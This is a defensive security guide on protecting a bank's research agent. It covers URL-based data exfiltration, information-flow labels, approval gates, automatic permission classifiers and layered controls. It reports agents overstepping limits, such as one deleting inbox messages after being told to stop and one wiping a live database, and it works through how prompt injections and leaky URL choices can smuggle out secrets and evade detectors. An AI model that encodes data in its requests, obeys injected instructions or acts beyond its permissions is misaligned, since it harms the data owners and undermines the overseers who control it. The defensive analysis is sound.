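Developers who build their own agents get a looser rule. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's current documentation, the tool still accepts links on fetched pages by default, though the url_sources setting can exclude them. Until 7 October 2026, the tool in Managed Agents could open addresses that hadn't appeared in the session, and the rule Anthropic introduced that day also accepts links on fetched pages. If the bank builds its agent on Anthropic's interface and keeps the defaults, the agent will have the same gap that Paul exploited.

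According to the documentation, the tool also accepts addresses in the output of the developer's own tools, even if that output repeats text Claude wrote. An agent with a code-running tool could therefore print an address containing the offer price and then fetch it. The url_sources setting can exclude individual tools, and the bank should exclude any that might repeat Claude's text.

Excluding links on fetched pages makes research slower. A ruling often links to the earlier rulings it relies on, and the agent would have to search for each of them. Excluding links also doesn't completely remove the channel, because the model still chooses which search results to open. An attacker with many pages in the search engine's index could assign a meaning to each, much as under OpenAI's rule, but getting the right pages into the results would take more work than putting links on a page.

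### How much a choice of address reveals

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an attacker can see requests to N permitted addresses, each request reveals at most log₂ N bits, because that is how many yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one of N addresses. With 36 addresses, the limit is 5.17 bits per request.

A 12-character name made of letters and digits contains at most 12 × 5.17 = 62 bits. With 36 addresses, the agent needs 12 requests to send the name. With 1,000 addresses, each request carries up to 9.97 bits, so seven requests are enough.

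| Addresses the attacker can observe | Most bits per request | Requests for a 12-character name | Characters that 5 requests can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.17 | 12 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 4 | 19 |

N counts only the addresses whose logs the attacker can read, so a permitted page on a competition authority's site does not increase N. The formula also leaves out information that an agent can convey by making no request or by the timing of its requests.

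In Paul's attack, each choice among 27 links carried up to 4.75 bits, or about 143 bits over 30 fetches. That was enough for a name, an employer and a city. The bank's secrets could take far fewer bits. An offer price between one penny and £100 a share has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so an agent could send it in three requests if it can choose among 36 addresses, or in two if it can choose among 1,000. A single request can reveal whether the bank is working on a particular merger, because that takes only one bit.

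### Caching, repeat visits and request limits

A cache keeps a copy of each page and uses it to answer repeat requests, so the site's server receives only the first request. Anthropic's tool caches pages by default. This garbles data stolen by the simplest kind of attack, which assigns one address to each letter. The name "hannah" would reach the attacker as "han". Embrace The Red suggests caching pages for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session.

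Neither measure affects an attack that never repeats an address. Radware's attack had a different set of numbered addresses for each character position, so spelling out a 12-character name would require 432 prepared addresses, each used at most once. Paul's links led to a longer address with every letter, so those addresses never repeated either.

Even with only 36 addresses, a ban on repeats does little to slow down a clever attacker. Twelve requests can carry 59 bits without repeats instead of 62 with them, so sending the 12-character name would take 13 requests. The ban is more useful because it limits the total data the agent can send. Once the agent has opened all 36 addresses, it can't send any more, so the total can't exceed about 138 bits, or 26 characters. With 1,000 addresses, the limit is more than 8,500 bits, which is too high to be useful.

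Limiting the number of requests limits the leak however the attacker encodes the data. With r requests, each to one of N observable addresses, the leak is at most r × log₂ N bits. Anthropic's max_uses setting limits fetches, but there is no limit by default. A limit of five would suit an assistant that looks up a fact or two. A research agent may need 200 fetches. With 1,000 observable addresses, those could leak nearly 2,000 bits, or about 385 characters, which is enough for the main terms of an offer.

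A limit per site is more practical, because the agent rarely needs more than a few pages from a site it has never used. An attacker could spread the pages over several domains, but that costs more, and it would also take longer if the bank refused newly registered domains. The bank should also count requests across runs, because a leak can continue after a chat ends. Radware got ChatGPT to save hostile instructions in its long-term memory, and it kept leaking data in later chats.

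*The Read-Only Lie* proposes a detector that flags rapid requests to one site when each address is one character longer than the last. It would have caught Paul's attack early, though it might also flag numbered pages of documentation. An attacker who knew about the detector could easily evade it by using addresses of equal length.

All these measures reduce the size of a leak but don't prevent it. They are worthwhile for a long secret, such as the text of the draft offer, but can't protect one short enough to fit in a single request.

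### Labels for private and untrusted data

Information-flow control can prevent the leak entirely by blocking the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Microsoft for language-model agents. Each piece of data gets a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted person could have written it. The agent's program assigns the labels, so the model can't change them.

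When the program combines two pieces of data, the result's labels carry the restrictions of both. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so by default the output gets the combined labels of everything there.

| Data in the analyst's run | Who may read it | Could an outsider have written it? |
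|---|---|---|
| The valuation | The deal team | No |
| A letter from the other company's lawyers | The deal team | Yes |
| A competition authority's page | Anyone | Yes |
| A context holding the valuation and the page | The deal team | Yes |

A policy then checks the labels before each tool call. The simplest policy forbids outward requests once private and untrusted data have mixed, because the untrusted text could then make the agent send out the bank's secrets. Trail of Bits' proposed origin rule follows the same idea. In the analyst's run, the restriction could begin before the agent opens any web page, since the lawyers' letter is both private and untrusted.

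Costa and colleagues divide this into two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. The second, the confidentiality policy, allows data to leave only if everyone who can see the channel may read the data. The confidentiality policy matters more for a research agent. The untrained model in *MosaicLeaks* revealed secrets in its search queries without any attacker, and a check for untrusted data alone would have missed this. The bank should therefore block searches and fetches as soon as a private document enters the context, whether or not the agent has read a hostile page.

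This is also the method's main drawback, because the labels only get stricter as the context grows. Reading a single private document would end the web research, and under the integrity policy, reading a single web page would rule out every consequential action.

### FIDES: keeping restricted data out of the context

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores it as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.

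Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model requests the emails and receives a variable name in place of their text. It passes that name to a second, quarantined model for summarising, then has the program send the result. The quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. An instruction injected into an email could spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient.

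Sometimes the planning model needs information from a variable's contents. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The label includes the format because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text can carry any amount. A policy might let a one-bit answer from an untrusted page influence an action that free text could not. The calculation is the same as for addresses, except that here the developer chooses N.

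Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks with planted injections. With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed more tasks on average than a basic planner, by 8% when both used GPT-4o and by 16% when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the policy checks off, hiding data in variables made FIDES 6.3% less useful than the basic planner, and every planner, including FIDES, was still open to practical attacks. The security therefore comes from the policies, and the hidden variables mainly preserve usefulness.

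FIDES tracks only data that moves directly from one place to another, so some information may still leak. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something from the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but decided that it would essentially ban every public action after the agent had read anything private. That ban may be acceptable for a bank with an unannounced merger.

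### CaMeL: a program written before any page is read

CaMeL also uses a planning model and a quarantined model, but the planning model writes the whole plan first. Working only from the user's request, it writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how an interpreter runs this program, recording where each value came from and checking a policy before every tool call. If a hostile page changes a recipient's address, the interpreter can trace the new address to an untrusted source and block the message.

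*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), which applies CaMeL to several agents working together, also says that the loss of usefulness is comparatively modest and the protection substantially better than with spotlighting or other simple defences. It predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

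AgentDojo tests office-assistant tasks, such as handling email, that usually need only a few steps. Its results for CaMeL and FIDES don't show how much less useful either defense would make an agent that reads hundreds of web pages.

### The objection that research cannot follow a fixed plan

Developers of research agents have a good reason to doubt that these designs would work for them:

1. The protection depends on choosing the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text.
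2. A research agent chooses its next search or page from what it has just read.
3. A plan written in advance can't leave room for such choices.
4. A research agent must therefore give up either the protection or the research.

Premise 1 is true of CaMeL but only partly true of FIDES, whose planning model decides one step at a time and may read an untrusted page directly. If it does, the policies restrict what it can do afterwards.

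Premise 2 is clearly true. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and answers would succeed for all possible data, and almost any research question is data-dependent.

Premise 3 is too strong, because a program written in advance can contain loops and conditions. For the analyst's question, it could search each authority's rulings for the past five years, have the quarantined model extract the parties, date and grounds from each ruling, and search again for any earlier ruling it cites. The agent would open pages that nobody had named beforehand, but a hostile page could not add a new kind of action, such as opening the merger folder.

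Such a program handles only situations that its author anticipated. If a ruling depended on a change in foreign investment law, a human researcher would start reading about that law, while the program would keep looking for cited rulings. The planning model could then write a new program, but it would need some information about what the agent had found. The developer could limit that information to a choice from a fixed list of topics, which would keep a stranger's influence small but exclude any topic not on the list. So the objection is right that a fixed plan makes research worse, probably much worse on unfamiliar subjects.

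The conclusion still doesn't follow, because separating public from private research also protects the folder, without a fixed plan. Within a single run, this needs only one label and a rule that the program switches off search and fetch once the agent opens the folder. Until then, the agent can change its plan freely. This doesn't protect the report from planted claims, but neither do CaMeL and FIDES, which let untrusted text reach the user. Costa and colleagues explicitly treat answers to the user as harmless in their policies.

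The objection does hold for tasks whose searches depend on private facts, like those in *MosaicLeaks*. A strict policy would block those searches, and a looser one would let them reveal something about those facts. Labels can show that a query depends on the valuation, but someone still has to decide whether the answer is worth the disclosure.

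## Human approval before an action

An approval gate pauses the agent's program until a person accepts or refuses a specific action, such as sending a query that depends on the valuation.

An approval gate must be able to prevent the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a gate from advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. Telling the model to ask first doesn't create a gate either, because the model may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

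When a person watches a run live, the agent doesn't wait for approval as it would at a gate. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. That works only if the person notices a mistake in time, which is hard when a research agent opens hundreds of pages within minutes. Reviewing the report afterwards can catch a planted claim but can't undo the leak of an offer price. When a user approves a whole type of action in advance, such as all web searches, nobody checks the individual queries.

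### Which steps deserve a gate

Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to undo and possible to judge from what is on the screen. Few steps in a research run meet all three conditions.

| Step | What a person can judge from the prompt | Sensible treatment at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Searching or fetching before the agent opens the merger folder | Little, and there is little to judge | No gate |
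| Opening an unverified address | Little, because the address may contain encoded data | Refuse automatically, and ask only if the page is important |
| Downloading a file | Little, because a file name reveals almost nothing | Scan the file and skip it if the scanner flags it |
| Opening the merger folder | Whether the web research is finished | Gate, then switch off web access |
| Running code | Something, if the code is short | Run it on an isolated machine without private data |
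| Signing in | Which site and which account | Gate every time |
| Sending a message or file | Recipient and content | Gate every time |
| Publishing | Content and audience | Gate every time, or leave the tool out |

The analyst's original agent can't run code, sign in, send email or publish. Leaving out a tool is safer than requiring human approval to use it, because nobody can approve a request by mistake.

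Human approval is especially unsuited to web addresses. Someone approving the ordinary-looking links in Ayush Paul's attack one at a time would have had little reason to object to any of them. A research agent's read-only requests can also leak data, yet 98.1% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant read-only permissions than other kinds.

### How to build the gate

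Suppose the bank gives its agent a tool for emailing the finished report. A gate on that tool could work like this:

1. Intercept the call. The agent's program compares every tool call with a list of gated actions before it runs anything. The model has no part in this check.
2. Save the state and pause. The program stores the conversation, the pending call and its place in the run, so that it can shut down while it waits.
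3. Show the exact action. The analyst sees the recipient's full address, the complete message and any attachments, along with a note that nobody can unsend the email. A prompt protects only if it truthfully describes the action, so the program builds the display from the call itself instead of using a summary by the model.
4. Bind the decision to that action. The program stores a hash of the tool's name and arguments with the approval, which is valid once. If the model then changes the recipient, the hashes no longer match and the program asks again.
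5. Set a time limit. If nobody answers within, say, an hour, the program treats the request as refused.
6. Resume. After an approval, the program runs the stored call without asking the model to write it again. After a refusal, it tells the model that the action is unavailable.
7. Log the result. The record includes what the screen displayed, who decided and when, and what the tool did.

Approval requests have a time limit because circumstances can change before someone responds. An analyst who approves on Monday an email drafted on Friday may not know that the offer in it has changed. If no one responds in time, the system has to refuse the request, because otherwise an unattended agent could get approval just by waiting.

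The bank should also store the saved state as carefully as the merger folder, since the state may contain passages from the valuation. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its Agents SDK for building agents, warns that a saved run includes the application's own data, and that any secrets in that data will go wherever the saved run goes.

### What the agent frameworks provide

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK include most of the code needed to pause and resume an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, leaves approval to the application.

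| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a gate starts | The developer calls `interrupt()` anywhere in the code, including inside a tool | The developer marks a tool as needing approval, always or under set conditions | The application decides |
| What the person sees | Whatever the developer passes to the call | Whatever the developer displays from the pending request, which includes the tool's name and arguments | The application should show the tool's inputs |
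| What one approval covers | Whatever the developer's code does next | One call, or the same tool for the rest of the run | Not specified |
| Time limit | None, it waits indefinitely | None described | Not specified |

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns that when a run resumes after a pause for human approval, LangGraph restarts the current step, so any code before the pause runs a second time. If that code sent an email, the recipient would get it twice. The developer should put the pause before the action and, after a long wait, check whether prices or policies have changed.

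OpenAI's SDK can apply a decision more broadly than the user may expect. By default, an approval covers only one call, identified by its ID. A developer can offer an "always approve" option, which covers later calls to the same tool until the run ends. An analyst who used it for one email to a colleague would also be approving later emails to anyone during that run. When an agent operates a computer's screen, one approval can cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking, so the prompt should list all of them.

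Neither framework's guide describes a way to reject approval requests automatically after a time limit, so the bank would need its own timer. Cloudflare offers one kind of approval that can wait for months or years and another with an expiry set by the developer.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says there "SHOULD" always be a person who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must" and allows exceptions, and the protocol requires no particular form of interaction. The rule for tool descriptions is stricter, as applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool's own statement that it only reads data is therefore not a good reason to skip human approval.

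Finished products can be harder to control than these frameworks. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which uses a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chat product had a "Needs approval" setting, but the product sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. A bank buying such a product should test what each setting does.

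### Whether people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command, although they may reject plans because they dislike them, not because they think them dangerous.

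Anthropic measured attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a bank's staff would be. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the real catch rate were several times higher than 13.6%, manual approval would still look weak.

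A third of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. In the same group, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true figures are probably worse. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

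This problem is older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues summarise research on browser warnings and Android permissions, which found that many people paid little attention to permission requests or didn't understand them. People also paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. The design of a warning affected how people responded, so a better prompt can help.

Approval prompts can fail even when there are few of them. Yan asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. They approved 40% of the unrequested actions.

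A second group used a model that handled routine actions and asked the person about ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of the seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action.

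Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. In the group that decided on everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. But about a third also let the assistant read their bank transactions or private messages, which it didn't need for the task. The simulation put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others, which makes the comparison with that group less certain.

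### An invented example of how catch rates fall

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an analyst can spare ten minutes to review a run, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. The analyst can then check 20 prompts properly and clicks "approve" on the rest. A careful check catches a harmful action 90% of the time. If one prompt in the run is harmful and the analyst can't tell in advance which one, the chance of catching it depends on the number of prompts:

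| Prompts in the run | Prompts checked carefully | Chance of catching the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 90% |
| 50 | 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 20 | 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 9% |

For N prompts, where N is more than 20, the chance is 90% × 20 ÷ N. Checking all 200 carefully would take 100 minutes, and the analyst could have done much of the research by hand in that time.

Now suppose the bank requires approval only for the ten riskiest steps, and that 60% of harmful actions occur at those steps. The analyst can check all ten, so the bank catches 60% × 90%, or 54%, of harmful actions. It misses the 40% that occur elsewhere but still catches six times as many as it would with 200 prompts. A real analyst's attention doesn't stop after a fixed number of prompts, and a person may notice something odd at a glance. The advantage disappears if the bank picks the wrong steps.

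### The case for automatic approval

Many users have already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, had allowed every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything. For these users, an automatic reviewer replaces little or no human review.

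Claude Code's auto mode allows tools that can't change anything and edits to files inside the current project. It sends other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, to a classifier. The classifier runs a fast check for anything suspicious, followed by a slower check with written reasoning only if the fast one flags the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no web pages, files or explanations from the agent. Instructions on a hostile page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

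When the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer approach. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex's sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and without Auto-review the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three, few enough for a person to think about each one.

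The strongest evidence for automatic approval comes from Anthropic's test with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both would have caught 943, so adding the testers would have raised the rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

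Published error rates for both products vary greatly with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits of the task were not.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions from Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, artificial data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
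| Auto mode, paid testers' commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | Not reported |
| The same tasks, only actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto-review, artificial overstepping | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Auto-review, artificial prompt injection | 0.7% | Not reported |
| Auto-review, requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | Not tested | 0.9% |

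The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30% (at 95% confidence). Ji and colleagues' figure is much higher partly because they designed their tasks to be difficult. More than a third of the actions in their test were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without using the classifier. Anthropic has improved auto mode since they published in April 2026, so the current rate may be lower.

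### The case against relying on it

Deciding what the user has consented to is harder than recognising danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite its history. The results from Ji and colleagues point to the same weakness. Research requests are often just as vague. "Find out how authorities treat such mergers" leaves unclear whether the agent may name the buyer in a query.

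The classifier may also fail to protect private documents. It doesn't receive the contents of files, so it probably can't detect that a figure in a search query came from the valuation. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer does receive tool outputs, so it could detect this. But those outputs can also include a hostile page that the agent has fetched. A rule that switches off search once the folder is open avoids both problems.

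An automatic reviewer can also fail against a determined attacker. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it does not guarantee security. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, though OpenAI has since released a new version. It is hard to tell from this test how much auto mode contributed to Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even with no permission checks.

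Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent tests. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These arguments support automatic review for routine steps that would otherwise require a long series of approval prompts. They don't justify relying on it alone when the merger report is sent outside the bank, because that happens rarely enough for a person to check each time. A second reviewer who didn't request the report could also check, since the analyst may be in a hurry to finish.

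If the bank builds its own agent on Anthropic's Agent SDK, it has to turn on automatic review itself. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but the Agent SDK still started in manual mode.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

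Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products or has a listed use in a sensitive area such as employment, education or credit. A research agent for past merger rulings is probably not high-risk, but the same software probably would be if an employer used it to evaluate job applicants or a court used it to research facts and law. If the bank repurposed its merger agent to evaluate job applicants, the bank could take on a provider's legal duties,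 even if another company had made the agent.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check which dates are in force.

An automatic reviewer can't meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act alone, because the article requires oversight by people, but it could reduce the number of decisions they face. An approval prompt that someone clicks through 200 times a day might also fail to comply, since the Act requires oversight to be effective and specifically mentions automation bias, which such a routine encourages.

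## Putting the controls into a pipeline

A team that has chosen its controls still has to order them and decide what the agent does when one fails. By now the bank's agent has a sandboxed headless browser, access to the merger folder and a tool for emailing the finished report. Its program switches off search and fetch as soon as the agent opens the folder.

### One ruling's path through the pipeline

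Suppose the agent's first search finds a ruling on a competition authority's site. The ruling and the agent's response to it pass these points:

1. Address check. The program looks up the site's numerical address and refuses it if it is internal.
2. Isolated browser. A sandboxed browser opens the page in its own network segment, on a machine with no confidential files.
3. File scan. The ruling turns out to be a PDF. The program looks up its hash, and an isolated parser extracts the text.
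4. Text labelling. The program records where the text came from and that an outsider could have written it. An injection detector checks it for commands.
5. Model. The model reads the text and writes another query, or asks to open the merger folder.
6. Outgoing check. The program compares the query with a list of names and figures that must not leave the bank. If the query passes, the results bring new addresses, which go back to the address check.
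7. Approval gate. The analyst decides whether the agent may open the folder and, later, whether it may email the report.
8. Log. Every other point sends a record to storage that the agent can't change.

Some of these steps must happen in this order. The program has to label text before adding it to the model's context, because it can't reliably separate the sources afterwards. The hash lookup comes before the parser because a malicious PDF can do damage during parsing. The outgoing check comes before the approval gate so the analyst doesn't review an email that the program would block anyway.

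The log needs its own credentials. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The company couldn't recover its backups because the same credentials gave access to the database and the backups. An agent that can write to its own log with an administrator's password could erase the log just as easily.

### When a control is down

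When a control isn't working, the program can either block the action (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). The table shows a sensible choice for each point at the bank.

| Point | If it is down | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Address check | Block | One name lookup, usually a fraction of a second |
| Isolated browser | Block | With SEChrome's monitoring, under 2% on browser benchmarks in its faster mode and 11% to 33% in its slower one |
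| File scan | Skip the file and list it in the report | Little for a hash lookup, minutes for a test run |
| Source labels | Treat the text as untrusted | Very little |
| Injection detector | Let through while the folder is closed | About 69% more text for models to process in Luo and colleagues' experiment |
| Model | The run stops | Most of the run's time and cost |
| Outgoing check | Block | Little for exact matching, an extra model call per query if a second model checks |
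| Approval gate | Refuse | About eight seconds per decision in Yan's simulation, longer for a careful check |
| Log | Pause the run | Storage, and the time of whoever reads it |

These figures come from different systems, so adding them up wouldn't give the delay for a whole run.

Blocking everything whenever any control fails would be disruptive. If the eight controls in the table each worked 99.5% of the time and failed independently, the pipeline would be blocked about 4% of the time. The bank can tolerate losing a single PDF or reading public pages for an hour without an injection detector, but not sending unchecked queries for an hour.

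Pausing when the log fails is worthwhile even though a log blocks nothing, because without it the bank might never find out about a leak. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages as well as control failures.

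A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. For example, an agent that relies on VirusTotal's free service may reach the daily lookup limit. If the program treats a missing answer as a clean result, every later file passes. Jarmak describes the same problem in software testing and recommends a third result, "indeterminate", for a check that can't be shown to have run on the right item.

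The program can retry an indeterminate check, but it shouldn't retry a refusal. Suppose a detector's answers vary at random and it catches a particular hostile page 90% of the time. If the program runs the detector up to three times and accepts any pass, the page gets through 27% of the time instead of 10%.

### The merger run with one control missing

In each of these four runs, one control is missing and the rest of the pipeline works as designed.

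**No browser sandbox.** A page about an old merger exploits a browser flaw that Google patched last week. The attacker gains control of everything the browser's user account can reach, including any keys stored on that machine. The merger folder is on another machine, so the attacker doesn't get it, but they can change the text of every page the browser opens for the rest of the run. The agent might fetch a genuine ruling from the right address and receive it with the outcome reversed. The source label would still name the competition authority, because the program can't detect that the browser altered the text.

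Suppose the pipeline has no malware scanner, and someone has broken into an authority's site and added a hostile macro to a spreadsheet of past rulings. The agent can't run macros, so nothing happens on its server. It attaches the spreadsheet to its report, and the analyst opens it on a laptop and allows macros. The attacker's program now has the analyst's access, including to the whole merger folder. None of the other controls applies, because the laptop isn't part of the pipeline.

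**Without data-loss prevention**, the analyst types the buyer's name into the question by mistake, and the agent sends it to the search provider along with "merger" and the target's industry. The rule that switches off the web doesn't help, because the name came from the question and the agent hasn't opened the folder. The offer price stays safe, but anyone who reads the query could guess that a deal is coming.

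Suppose the pipeline has no approval gate. A letter from the other company's lawyers contains a hidden instruction to email a summary of the valuation to an outside address for "verification", and the model follows it. Data-loss prevention would block the exact offer price, but the model writes "a premium of just under a fifth", which isn't on its list of blocked terms, so the email goes out and reveals the main term of the offer. With a gate, the analyst would have seen the unfamiliar address, though people approve such requests more often than they should.

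The bank could prevent this last leak without relying on a person by hard-coding the analyst as the email tool's only recipient.

### Which threats each control affects

The table assumes the bank has configured each control correctly. It leaves out the log, which only helps people find and repair damage afterwards.

| Threat | Address check and firewall | Browser sandbox | File scan | Injection detector | Web off once the folder opens | Data-loss prevention | Approval gate |
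|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page exploits a browser flaw | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Request to an internal address | Stops | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Macro in a file for the analyst | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Model obeys an injected instruction | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
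| Planted false claim in the report | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Folder contents leave in a query or address | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Stops | Reduces | No effect |
| Name typed by the analyst leaves in a query | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
| Report emailed to an outsider | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces |

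Both controls marked "Stops" apply fixed rules whether or not anything looks hostile. The file scan would also be marked "Stops" for macros if the program attached only disarmed copies. The bank depends on source checks and the analyst's own knowledge to guard against a planted claim.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. That is correct only if the misses are independent. The general formula is:

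share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the first check misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those, 1% get through both, or 100 out of 10,000. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. If the same trick defeats both checks every time, the second adds nothing and 10% get through, or 1,000 out of 10,000.

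In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, paid testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two checks had been independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both auto mode and the testers, but 10.4% did. Commands that get past the software apparently tend to get past people too, perhaps because they look like something the user asked for.

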